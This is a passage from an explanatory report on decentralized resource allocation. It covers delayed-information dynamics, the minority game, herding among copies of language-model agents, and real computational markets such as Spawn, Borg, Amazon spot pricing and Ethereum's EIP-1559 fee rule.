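### Prediction, preferences and switching costs

Agents could also estimate current usage from old reports. If resource 1 had 60% of the agents ten minutes ago and 65% five minutes ago, an agent might guess that it has 70% now. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman studied such agents in *Collective Behavior of Predictive Agents* (1990). Agents that extrapolated from past usage responded to the system's behaviour but didn't account for the effect of their own predictions. Agents that reasoned from a model of the other agents did extremely well when the model was accurate,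 but could do very badly when it was slightly wrong. A hybrid that corrected its model from observed behaviour worked better. Good prediction removes the effect of the delay without changing the efficient allocation.

*Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* (Thomas and Sycara, 1998) compares two ways of making agents differ permanently, by giving them different preferences for the two resources or different costs of switching between them.

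Fixed preferences spread the agents out, but some of them then stay on the worse resource. If the agents face the earlier payoffs and make no errors, but have biases towards resource 1 spread evenly between −1 and 1, the rest point has 66% of them on resource 1 instead of 75%, and the average payoff is 6.19 instead of 6.25. This rest point stays stable for delays of up to about 2.0/α, whereas without the biases any delay would make it unstable. Fixed preferences therefore work much like errors in the agents' estimates, and Thomas and Sycara proved that such preferences always move the rest point away from the efficient one.

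Switching costs avoid this loss. Suppose the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If resource 1's payoff is 0.3 higher, only the 15% of agents on resource 2 with costs below 0.3 will move. As the gap closes, fewer agents have a reason to move, and when the payoffs are equal none do, so the rest point is the same as without the costs. Thomas and Sycara proved that an infinitely large population of this kind converges to it. Under certain conditions, payoffs in simulations were close to the best possible.

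*Heterogeneity, Root-finding, and Decentralization* (Thomas and Sycara, 1998) uses the same idea to imitate a central algorithm. If Newton's method would move 4% of the agents, the designer can vary the agents' responses so that about 4% of them react to the current payoffs, without communicating with each other. The paper also applies this to Gallager's routing algorithm, which Wellman's market with middlemen resembled, and reports results comparable to those of the original algorithm.

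Youssefmir and Huberman let 5,000 agents, all with reports 10 time units old, switch among 20 preferences according to each one's payoff. They predicted from their equations that the population would settle where the two resources had equal payoffs, which in this example is the efficient allocation. Switching in this way can therefore correct the loss that fixed preferences cause, but the simulated population again had bursts.

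Rewarded delays return the population to the rest point it would have with no delay, leaving only the small loss from the agents' errors. In an open system, rewards have another advantage over switching costs, because an agent that adopts a strategy with a higher payoff is already acting in its owner's interest. With switching costs, an owner can gain by setting their own agent's cost to zero, just as they can by making it reconsider more often.

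### The minority game

The minority game is a simpler model of the same problem. In each round, an odd number of agents choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each agent has a few fixed strategies, and each strategy specifies a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides. If agents remember two rounds, there are four possible sequences, so a strategy is a list of four choices. After every round, each agent scores all its strategies by whether they would have won and plays the one with the highest score.

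If all scores start at zero, agents with the same pair of strategies always rank the two the same way. They all switch in the same round, and the population overshoots. Learning doesn't make their choices differ, because they all learn from the same public record.

In *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, Wong, Lim and Gao gave each agent's strategies random starting scores. After each round, only agents whose two strategies have nearly equal scores switch between them, so fewer agents move together. Over a wide range, doubling their measure of diversity halved the variance in the number of agents choosing each side. The starting scores favour strategies rather than sides, so this diversity keeps the average split even and preserves the efficient allocation.

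The head starts help only when the number of possible sequences is less than about 0.3 times the number of agents. With 1,001 agents, that means a memory of up to eight rounds. With longer memories, the head starts made no difference.

### Do copies of one language model differ enough?

Many language-model agents may be copies of one model with nearly identical instructions. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna one job each and a choice of two servers, one that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten it rejected then all went to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting returned to the larger one. This happened in all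 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the groups finished their jobs sooner.

The two-road experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, run with copies of GPT-5.4 mini, produced similar swings over a longer period. With no public report, each agent knew only its own recent journeys, yet 99% of them changed roads every day. Journeys averaged 96 minutes, compared with 60 for an even split. When a message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average fell to 64 minutes. When the message also warned that others might switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. They were still on that other road after 100 rounds, although an agent that switched alone could have cut its journey from about 95 minutes to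 26.

Groups of 20 people played the same game and averaged 62 minutes, with or without the warning, which is about what they would average if they chose roads by coin toss. Some people usually took the road that had been less crowded, others usually avoided it, and they tended to keep these habits. The agents' habits differed little more than they would by chance. The human results fit the idea that diversity stabilises a population, but the experiment didn't vary people's diversity directly.

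The effect depends on the model. The warning also lengthened journeys for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by about 3 and 5 minutes, and neither locked onto one road. GPT-5.4 mini didn't either when the researchers turned on its reasoning. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, locked onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

Whether a population stabilises itself also depends on how software describes the situation to the agents. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 17 copies of a model moved around a circle after reading where the others were, with no instruction to line up. When GPT agents were drawn towards one another, they lined up in all 12 runs with a short numerical summary and in none with a histogram. At the stronger of two settings, Claude agents did the reverse.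 A designer therefore can't tell from the choice of model alone whether its copies will move together.

Seeing more of what others do can also make crowding worse. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of a small model decided in each of 20 rounds whether to visit a bar that was pleasant only when no more than 70% of them came. The researchers varied how many of the others' past choices the agents could see, and the group tended to do worse as the agents saw more. In games that rewarded agreement or shared discoveries, however, extra information tended to help or make no difference.

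Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, found the same contrast when they compared language models with people. The models were extremely good at choosing the same action when matching was rewarded. They also adjusted when differing was rewarded, but were worse than people at staying different.

### Giving each copy a different number

Copies of a model can behave differently if they receive different inputs. In another test by Ezaki and colleagues, nine agents each had one last chance to get a job processed. The larger of two servers could take six jobs and the smaller could take two. All nine agents had evidence that the larger server was working again after a failure. If they all chose it, they completed six jobs, while a good division would have completed eight. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server with a probability of 74%,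 they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average, the highest average possible for identical agents choosing independently.

The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to the agents' instructions, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each agent got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
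|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose the larger server about as often when they shared a number (160 of 216 times) as when their numbers differed (158 of 216). The improvement came entirely from how those choices were distributed within each group. When Sol's number was below 0.7 in a related test, it never chose the smaller server, and when the number was higher, it usually did. A shared number therefore pushed the whole group toward the same server.

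*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a task where a target fraction of the agents should take part. In all seven settings that used reasoning, the models' choices depended on an irrelevant identification code. Some models took part if the code fell below a threshold. With random codes, these agents took part at a rate of 29% to 33%, close to the target of one third. But this rule works only if the codes are well mixed.

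Haiku agents did not use their numbers until they were given a rule for doing so. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use the smaller server and let the rest choose, Haiku groups went from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.33. The same rule made Luna groups do worse, because too many of the agents that were free to choose also picked the smaller server. A rule that specified every agent's choice gave 7.46 jobs for both Sol and Haiku, which is close to the best possible result. But such a rule has to be set centrally by someone who knows the servers' capacities.

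Giving agents different messages can have some of the same effect as giving them different numbers. In groups of 20 agents on the two roads, journeys averaged 71 minutes when everyone saw the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when everyone got the warning. When five got the warning and 15 saw the times, the average was 65 minutes. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* attributes this shorter average to the two groups' opposite tendencies, which partly cancel out, as do the reactions of agents with reports of different ages.

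### Would a mixture of models be more stable?

Models from different companies may be more alike than they seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so models may become less varied as they improve.

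*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on how much we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are compared. For example, models can all miss a question because it is hard for everyone, without having copied one another's habits. Forecasting errors are also only indirect evidence about how agents would choose between two servers.

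Mixed groups of AI agents can coordinate worse than chance. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, groups of four agents, drawn from GPT, Gemini and Claude models, shared a resource that could serve two at a time. Small models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and large models in 72.5%, compared with 31.25% for agents that toss coins. The groups also differed in their personality instructions and in how much randomness the researchers added, so model size may not explain the difference between small and large models.

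The agents' instructions could matter more than the choice of model. With three agents and room for one, groups of cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, about the same as agents that choose it at random with a probability of one third. Groups of optimistic agents overloaded it in 89% of rounds. The optimists' choices were hardly correlated from round to round, but nearly all of them asked for the resource nearly all the time. Diversity prevents agents from moving together, but it doesn't prevent overload when their total demand is too high.

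Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that diversity can cause overload. He ran seven agents on six small language models, with a resource that could serve between one and six agents. Agents with varied models and the ability to learn overloaded the resource more often than his simplest population did when it could serve fewer than half of the agents, and less often when it could serve more than half. In one version the agents formed groups, typically two opposing groups of three and one agent alone. A group of three overloads a resource that can serve two agents, but not a resource that can serve four.

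The result is weaker evidence against diversity than it looks. Johnson calls the models in his simplest population "identical", but each agent tosses its own coin, weighted so that average demand matches capacity. Real copies of a model usually choose far less independently. When the resource was very scarce, the population that combined identical models with learning did worst. His comparison therefore favours well-chosen randomness over model diversity, but it doesn't favour uniform models.

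### Do language-model agents follow rewards?

Hogg and Huberman's mechanism requires a variety of strategies and agents that move towards the ones that work better. On the two roads, GPT-5.4 mini agents that had received the warning did the opposite. After a slow journey, they changed roads only 3% of the time, and the few that reached the fast road went back to the crowded one the next day.

When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents kept avoiding the emptier road, while the people learned from the same payoffs to take it. The share of people choosing that road rose from 62% in the early rounds to 95% in the last ten. Over the whole game, the people averaged 44 minutes per journey and the agents 80.

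Showing the agents the previous day's travel times alongside the warning reduced their average journey only from 95 to 86 minutes. But *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* didn't test the reward mechanism. Each agent could see its own last five journeys but not how well other agents' strategies had worked, so it had no successful example to copy.

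## What happened when markets for computer time were built?

Researchers and companies have tested these ideas on real machines with real users. The Xerox group that modelled the effects of late information also built one of the first working markets.

### How Spawn worked

Spawn, which Waldspurger and colleagues described in 1992, sold time on idle office workstations. Each machine sold its next slice of time, usually a minute, in a sealed second-price auction that closed just before the current slice ended. The winner had the machine to itself for that slice, and a bidder with no competitors paid nothing. The team also tried open auctions with rising bids, which produced about the same prices but needed many more messages.

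A running task could keep its machine for another time slice by paying the going price. Spawn needed this rule because it couldn't move a task to another machine or restart one that had stopped. If a task used more time than it had bought, Spawn shut it down.

The team designed Spawn mainly for large jobs that split into many parts. Their test programs were Monte Carlo simulations, which average the results of many independent random trials, so extra machines are always useful. Each job formed a tree, with a manager program at the top that received a steady income and divided it among the tasks below. Those tasks could divide their shares again, but no manager could create money.

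Suppose a job receives 8 units a minute and divides them equally among four tasks. If a one-minute slice costs 2 units, all four tasks can run continuously. If the price rises to 4, each task can afford only every other slice, and the job shrinks to about two machines. It grows again when the price falls, without direction from a scheduler. Tasks from the same job could declare themselves friendly, so that the auction excluded one task's bid when setting the price for another.

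The market determined individual allocations, but human administrators still decided whose work mattered most by setting each user's income. Users could earn more by selling time on their own workstations.

### Did funding buy a fair share?

With one job on nine otherwise idle machines, Spawn ran about 90% as many trials per second as the same machines could run without it. Doubling the time slices to two minutes cut the overhead from 10.3% to 7.6%. Most of the overhead came from detailed logging and from loading every program from a single file server.

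Waldspurger and colleagues then ran competing jobs with different incomes. They called an allocation fair if each job's share of processor time was close to its share of the money.

| Test | Shares of funding | Shares of processor time |
|---|---|---|
| 36 simulated machines, three jobs | 63%, 31%, 6% | 68%, 26%, 6% |
| 64 simulated machines, three jobs | 50%, 33%, 17% | 52%, 31%, 17% |
| 6 real machines, one urgent job and two others | 70% for the urgent job | About 60% for the urgent job |

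In the last test, the urgent job arrived while the other two were running. It won its first slice about two and a half minutes later, then quickly took over most of the machines. A scheduler with strict priorities would have started it at once, but would have given the other two jobs nothing while the urgent job had work to do. The auctions on this small network produced the flexible priority system that Drexler and Miller had predicted.

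### Could so few machines support a price?

A market with six sellers might have had no stable price. But the average price should be predictable, as in the escalating-bid auction, because tasks eventually spend all their income. If tasks receive a total of $0.06 a second and spend it on six machines, the price should average $0.01 a second per machine.

| Network | Money entering per second | Predicted price | Measured price | Typical fluctuation |
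|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 real machines | $0.06 | $0.0100 | $0.0098 | 13% |
| 12 real machines | $0.06 | $0.0050 | $0.0049 | 14% |
| 64 simulated machines | $12 | $0.1875 | $0.1879 | 14% |

Prices also responded to changes in demand. On six machines, the price had settled at $0.0033 with two equally funded jobs running when a third job arrived with as much money as the other two combined. The third job won its first slice of computer time 75 seconds later, and within a few auctions the price had doubled to $0.0067. A simulation with 36 machines behaved the same way.

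In a network with two kinds of workstation, the faster kind ran the test program 1.4 times as fast as the slower kind. Its price settled at about 1.7 times the slower kind's price, so the faster machines were correctly priced higher, but by more than their speed advantage.

The average price showed no sustained swings in these experiments, although the Xerox group had feared it would. But the experiments used only a few similar jobs, and none had an owner trying to outguess the others. The experiments are good evidence that a small market can find a price, but weaker evidence about a large open system.

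### Where Spawn fell short

Spawn had mixed results when scaled up to large networks, where each machine exchanged prices with only four neighbours. Well-funded tasks near the top of a task tree tended to start close together, and so did their poorer descendants, so prices were high in some parts of the network and low in others. The team removed the lasting price differences by having each manager fund only its two most cost-effective tasks.

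Even then, earnings took longer to equalize in larger simulated networks. With 16 machines, the spread in the auctions' total earnings fell to 13% of the average within 25 slices. With 64 machines, it was still about 25% after 50 slices. Waldspurger and colleagues blamed the slow flow of information and suggested that machines also contact a few randomly chosen distant machines. As in the building-control market, performance depended on how much each agent could learn about the rest of the system.

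The auctions also caused instability. In a test with one machine and three bidders, whose incomes were $1, $2 and $3 per auction, the price averaged the expected $6 but kept moving between $3 and $8. A winner had less money left for the next auction, so the highest bids rose and fell as the bidders took turns spending their savings. Over a long run, the bidders received 16%, 31% and 53% of the slices, respectively, close to their shares of the money, but these percentages varied a lot over short periods.

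In the long run, the auction divided the processor in proportion to income, so the team proposed skipping the auction and dividing it that way directly. This would give a steady price with much less communication. But Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues pointed out in *Tycoon* that fixed weights don't let users show that one of their jobs is worth more than another.

Spawn also had no protection against users who forged money or cheated, and jobs had to handle machine failures themselves. Starting a task was slow, so small tasks weren't worth selling. The team called Spawn "somewhat fragile and awkward to use" as a research tool.

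### Why didn't research markets spread?

Lai observed in *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* (2005) that few economic proposals for sharing computers had become operational, let alone commercial. The markets that reached real users help explain why.

*The POPCORN Market* (Regev and Nisan, 1998) describes POPCORN, which extended the idea to the whole internet and ran for more than a year. People sold processor time by opening a web page, which ran small pieces of other people's programs in the browser. In return, they earned "popcoins" or got to play a game on the page. In simulations, POPCORN's best auction achieved 96% of the greatest possible gains from trade. But every transaction passed through one central market, which could handle only about 70 buyers and sellers on a local network.

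Bellagio was a market on PlanetLab, a research network of several hundred machines around the world. PlanetLab divided each machine equally among its active users, which left the network almost unusable before conference deadlines. In 2005, AuYoung and colleagues began auctioning extra shares of processor time. On a machine with 50 active users, a winner could get nearly 6% of the processor instead of 2%. The market received 23 bids over several months and closed that summer. The ordinary share was free and immediate, the auctions ran only every four hours, and many experiments were limited by memory or disk speed rather than processor time.

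Mirage, a similar market for 148 wireless sensors at an Intel laboratory, was much busier because users had no other way to get a sensor. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) reports that Mirage allocated 312,148 sensor-hours in four months. Bids per sensor-hour varied by a factor of more than 10,000, and prices rose exponentially before deadlines.

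Some of Mirage's users also learned to exploit its rules. One user bid 1,590 units for 97 sensors for 32 hours, or 0.51 per sensor-hour. A second user bid 130 for 40 sensors for four hours and won, because that came to 0.81 per sensor-hour. That left 57 sensors, too few for anyone who needed all 97, and the second user got them with two more bids, of 5 and 1. In total, the second user paid 0.35 per sensor-hour for all 97 sensors, less than the first user had offered.

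Shneidman and colleagues thought such markets faced deeper problems than their auction rules. Users have to put a value on what they want, and few researchers can say what four hours of processor time is worth a week before a deadline. Users also have to predict what they will need, often hours or days ahead. If they ask for too little, they may win too little to be useful, and if they ask for too much, they are more likely to lose to a smaller request.

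Sellers have trouble defining the goods because programs need resources in combination. Memory is useless without some processor time, and a program that runs short of memory may use the disk so heavily that it slows everything else down. A seller can offer fixed bundles, or sell each resource separately and risk selling combinations that don't work. In the early designs, programs faced these choices too, but in practice a person had to make them by filling in an unfamiliar bidding form.

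Nearly all these markets used an internal currency, which was a further source of difficulty. Such a currency is easy to introduce because mistakes cost nobody real money, but heavy users can run out of it, others may hoard it, and prices rise if each newcomer arrives with a fresh supply. An organisation that rarely needs the network has little reason to maintain its machines in return for money it can't spend elsewhere. Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money, although they knew that researchers disliked the idea of losing a machine to a richer group.

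Bellagio and Mirage tried to manage their currency with a tax. Every four hours, each system took 5% of whatever an account held above a set level and shared out the proceeds, so an account lost half of any excess in a little over two days. This discouraged hoarding, but it also kept users from saving in March for a deadline in May.

Shneidman and colleagues were still optimistic, because newer software made it easier to isolate users from one another and solve complicated auctions. But they warned that users might prefer a simple system even if it allocated resources less well. Nearly all PlanetLab users preferred the simple system.

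### One scheduler for ten thousand machines

While these markets struggled, Google built a central scheduler far larger than any of them, called Borg. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports that it ran hundreds of thousands of jobs. Borg divides Google's machines into cells, typically of about 10,000 each, and a central controller in each cell decides which machine runs each task. Some cells received more than 10,000 new tasks a minute.

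Waldspurger and colleagues had thought central scheduling impractical for large networks whose conditions keep changing. Borg made it workable by using approximate solutions. Its scheduler treats identical tasks as a group, reuses earlier calculations, and checks machines in random order until it finds enough suitable ones. With these shortcuts, it could place a cell's entire workload from scratch in a few hundred seconds, whereas it hadn't finished after three days when they were turned off.

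Borg also tolerates old information. Its scheduler works from a copy of the cell's records, and if a decision is based on outdated facts, the controller rejects it and the scheduler tries again. A bad decision therefore affects one task for a short time, whereas an old report can send thousands of tasks to the same machine when every agent acts on it independently.

Google's engineers were no better at predicting their needs than PlanetLab's researchers, and often asked for more than they used. Borg therefore measures what each task uses and lends the rest of its reservation to less urgent work. In a typical cell, about a fifth of the workload ran on these reclaimed resources. Measuring use can replace some of the information a market would get from its users, but it can't show how much a job is worth.

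Google's Borg relies on priorities and on quotas that limit how much each team can request at each priority. High-priority quota costs more than low-priority quota, so teams have a reason not to mark everything urgent. Google uses something like a price when it decides how much each team may use, but not when it places individual tasks.

All of this depends on common ownership, which lets Google inspect its programs, interrupt them and overrule the people who wrote them. Borg is strong evidence against the claim that central allocation must fail at large scale, but it provides little evidence about machines whose owners have no authority over one another.

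Much of today's cloud computing combines central scheduling with prices. Kubernetes, an open-source system that Google engineers based on their experience with Borg, normally uses one scheduler per cluster of machines. Cloud companies rent machines to outside customers, mostly at prices they set themselves, though for eight years Amazon appeared to be an exception.

### Did Amazon's spot prices follow supply and demand?

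In December 2009, Amazon began selling spare capacity as "spot instances", virtual machines that it could take back at short notice. Customers set a maximum hourly price, and their machines ran while the spot price stayed at or below it. Everyone paid the same spot price. *The Price Is (Not) Right* calls this the first large-scale public use of market-based allocation, after decades of research.

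Amazon said the price changed with supply and demand, but didn't explain how it calculated the price. In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, first published in 2011, Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues tried to work out the method from 64 price histories, covering eight kinds of machine in four regions with two operating systems.

For each machine, they calculated the share of time that a given bid would have been high enough. This share rose in a straight line across a narrow band of prices, usually to 95% or more, and then levelled off. For many kinds of Linux machine in Ireland, Singapore and California, the band covered the same fractions of the ordinary price. Independent customers bidding in three markets would have been very unlikely to produce such a match.

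Inside the band, a simple random process reproduced the prices:

next change = −0.7 × last change + random noise

After a 1-cent rise, for example, the next change would on average be a 0.7-cent fall. Prices were in the band about 98% of the time. The researchers concluded that Amazon was generating a hidden reserve price, the lowest price it would accept, and that customers' bids rarely affected the price.

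The 2013 version of the study also compared the spot prices with demand on three other clouds. That demand followed a clear weekly cycle, but the spot prices did not. The researchers also found signs of a real auction with a fixed minimum price during the first few weeks, and thought that the rare prices above the band probably reflected demand.

They suspected that Amazon usually had more spare machines than customers for them. In Spawn, a bidder without competitors paid nothing. A company that sells most of its machines at full price has good reason not to give the rest away, because customers might wait for the free ones. Agmon Ben-Yehuda later told the trade magazine DCD that she had no objection to a reserve price. The problem was that Amazon had attributed its prices to supply and demand, and people had based research and business plans on that explanation.

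The evidence is strong for the period it covers, mainly the first half of 2010, but Amazon's method may have changed later. *Deconstructing the 2017 Changes to AWS Spot Market Pricing* (Baughman, Caton and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 million price changes and found that fewer happened at weekends in the second half of 2017. This suggests that demand had more influence by then.

### Extreme bids and the end of bidding

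Customers soon learned to avoid interruptions by bidding far more than a machine was worth, since everyone paid the spot price and not their own bid. This cost nothing extra until several customers did it at once and there weren't enough machines for all of them. The head of a company that resold Amazon's services told DCD that prices sometimes reached 1,000 times their usual level, until Amazon capped them at ten times the ordinary price.

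When a single slice is sold under the second-price rule, the best bid is what the slice is worth to the bidder. A spot customer, however, could lose hours of work if the machine was taken away halfway through a job, so a very high bid served as insurance. More elaborate strategies don't seem to have helped much. Sharma, Irwin and Shenoy argued in *How Not to Bid the Cloud* that a wide range of bids gave equally good results, and that a customer who lost one kind of machine could usually find another kind with spare capacity.

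In November 2017, Amazon dropped bidding for spot machines, so customers could just request one. AWS said in *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017) that prices would follow long-term trends in supply and demand. Chelupati and Pary told customers in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model* to expect prices to change over days and weeks.

Prices became much steadier. Baughman and colleagues found that their typical variation fell from 87.9% of the average price to 7.9%, and that each price lasted more than 85 times as long. The effect on cost is less clear. According to DCD, *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing*, by George, Wolski and colleagues, found average increases of 37% to 61%. Baughman and colleagues give an average change of 11.55%, but call it a fall in one sentence and an increase in the next.

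The steadier price also carried less information. Rich Wolski's team had built a tool for American universities that calculated what to bid for a 99% chance of keeping a machine for a day. It stopped working after the change. Under the old system, customers could see from a rising price that machines were running short. Now Amazon could run out of machines and start taking them back while the price stayed the same. Wolski called the result "dynamically changing retail pricing".

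AWS now sets the prices itself, according to its *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing*. Customers can still save up to 90%, so the scheme succeeds as a way of selling spare machines, though not as a market in which bids set the price. Rackspace, a smaller cloud company, brought back auctions for its own spare capacity in 2024, according to its *History of Spot Instances*.

### How Ethereum sets its fee

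Until 2021, Ethereum's users competed for space in each block of transactions through a first-price auction. Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019) proposed a replacement in *EIP-1559*, which Ethereum adopted in August 2021. Each block now has a base fee that every transaction in it must pay, and a fixed formula adjusts the fee after every block:

new base fee = old base fee × [1 + ⅛ × (space used − target) / target]

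The target is half of a full block. A block that meets the target leaves the fee unchanged, a full block raises it by 12.5%, and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. Five full blocks in a row raise the fee by about 80% (1.125⁵ ≈ 1.80). Ethereum destroys the base fee, so block producers can't profit by filling blocks with their own transactions. They can still earn money by choosing the order of other people's transactions.

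This is an unusually pure case of central rule-setting, because no one decides whose transaction goes through and no one can adjust the price by hand. Users know the exact fee for the next block before they commit, so they don't act on the outdated information that caused trouble in Huberman and Hogg's model. The fee can still overshoot, because it responds to the last block rather than to demand for the next one.

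Suppose enough users arrive before each block to fill it, and those who find the fee too high leave. If the values they place on a transaction are spread evenly between 90 and 110, a fee of 100 attracts half the users and meets the target. If the fee starts at 101, it moves to 99.7 in the next block, then 100.1, and soon settles. But if the values are spread evenly between 95 and 105, the fee goes from 101 to 98.5, 102.2, 96.5, 104.9, 92.0 and 103.6. It never settles, and nearly full blocks alternate with nearly empty ones even though demand hasn't changed.

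If *w* is the width of the range, each new block multiplies a small error in the fee by 1 − 25/*w*. Errors shrink only if *w* is greater than 12.5, an eighth of the fee. With narrower ranges, users are so alike that a small change in price attracts or repels almost all of them at once. Ethereum's fee therefore has the same weakness as a population of agents with very accurate information, and diversity stabilizes both.

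### Chaos with a good average

In *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021) proved that the fee settles if its adjustment steps are small enough, but that larger steps can produce oscillation and chaos. Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) examined the first month of real data in *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* and found that blocks met the target size on average, but that sizes swung sharply from one block to the next.

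They also found that the fee rose too slowly when demand suddenly jumped. The fee takes 20 full blocks to rise tenfold, or four minutes with a block every 12 seconds. Larger steps would shorten this but worsen the swings. They proposed a step that changes size with conditions, which did better than the fixed step in their simulations.

Swings in block size slightly raise the average size. A full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875, or 0.984, so equal numbers of each would slowly lower the fee. If every block is either full or empty, the fee stays level only when about 53% of them are full, which makes the average block about 6% larger than the target.

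In *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022), Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues proved that Ethereum's blocks exceed their target size by at most about 6% on average, however chaotic the fee becomes. In practice, the excess was 2.9% before Ethereum changed how it produces blocks in 2022, and 2.0% afterwards.

Blocks can meet the target size on average while individual users wait or overpay. But Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, found that waiting times fell after the change and that users in the same block paid more similar prices. The overall level of fees hardly changed, as one would expect, because the rule didn't increase the supply of space.

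### Which early predictions came true?

Huberman and Hogg's main warning has held up well. Ethereum's fee oscillates without any outside disturbance when many similar users respond strongly to the same signal. The model was less useful for predicting how much damage the oscillations would do. In the earlier example with two resources, the swings reduced the agents' payoff by a sixth, while Ethereum's average block size stays within a few per cent of its target. The difference is partly because Ethereum's formula limits how far the fee can move at each step.

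Miller and Drexler expected markets to become more useful as networks grew and brought together people with different goals. Paying did become the normal way to get computing power from another company. But they had imagined many competing sellers, whose prices would reflect what a resource was worth elsewhere. A spot customer who wanted Amazon's machines could buy only from Amazon, which controlled the supply and the rules of the sale.

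The early papers were right that central direction would survive inside a larger system of trade, but they expected it mainly among pieces of software too small to bargain. Borg centrally manages cells of about 10,000 machines each. Where one company owns both the machines and the programs, the overhead of trading has favoured central direction at a much larger scale than the papers suggested.

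## Can a computational market withstand free riders, cheats and attackers?

Google can inspect, interrupt or rewrite any program that Borg runs. No trader in an open market has that power over a stranger's program, so traders need another form of protection. Miller and Drexler thought that markets would reward cooperation, provided the computer system made force and theft impossible. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), they relied on encapsulation to protect property and on public-key cryptography to protect money and trademarks. Public-key cryptography lets anyone check a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Miller and Drexler expected theft in such a system to be as impossible as travelling faster than light.

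### How can one program keep another out?

Encapsulation protects a program's contents, while capability security controls which other programs can access it. *Markets and Computation* lists three ways for program A to gain access to program B. A may have started with access because its creator had it, received access in a message from a program that already had it, or created B.

The route planner in the earlier example starts with access to the map program because its creator had that access. The traveller's request then gives it access to an account, which might hold 5 units. The planner can't reach the traveller's other accounts or private letters, even if it knows they exist. Traditional desktop systems, by contrast, let a program open any file its user could open.

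Capability security also saves small programs a lot of work. A program's creator can make sure that only trusted programs can send it messages. Otherwise, every program would have to check who sent each message and whether the sender had a right to send it.

This protection has to operate at a lower level than any program that might attack. An interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for a secure language can run on an insecure machine and protect the programs inside it from one another, but a program outside it can still overwrite its memory. The machine's owner can also open the case and attack the hardware. *Markets and Computation* therefore proposes a sealed box that erases its secret key if its sensors detect tampering, making the encrypted software on its disks unreadable.

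Even perfect protection only controls access. The map program can still take the planner's money and send back a map of the wrong city. Capability security limits the traveller's loss to the 5 units in the account, but it can't ensure that the map is good.

### What if a program makes copies of itself?

If two owners share a processor under round-robin scheduling, either can get a larger share by starting more processes, and the other can respond in the same way.

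Suppose each process uses 1% of the processor in overhead. With one process each, two owners each get 49% of the processor for useful work. An owner who runs nine processes against one gets 81%. Both owners therefore have a reason to add processes until each has 25, when neither gains by adding or removing one. Overhead then takes half the processor's time, and each owner gets 25% for useful work.

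*Markets and Computation* proposes instead that owners buy time slices. If two owners each buy half, the overhead of each owner's processes comes out of that owner's half. An owner who runs 25 processes is then left with 25% of the processor, while an owner who runs one process still gets 49%. Spawn's funding rules had a similar effect, because all of a job's tasks shared one income.

### Predators and traders

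In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler examine what kinds of behaviour spread under different sets of rules. They use the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that small numbers of newcomers with a different strategy can't displace once it is common.

Miller and Drexler take their example from Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two programs choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The winner of both tournaments was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Miller and Drexler simulated a population that mixed tit for tat with "suckers", which always cooperate, and "con men", which always cheat. The table shows what each strategy scores over 200 rounds.

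| Strategy | Against a sucker | Against tit for tat | Against a con man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucker | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 600 | 600 | 199 |
| Con man | 1,000 | 204 | 200 |

Con men do well while suckers are common, but they eventually run out of victims, and players who use tit for tat replace them. Even when almost every player is a con man, those who use tit for tat earn more than the con men once they make up about 1 in 400 players.

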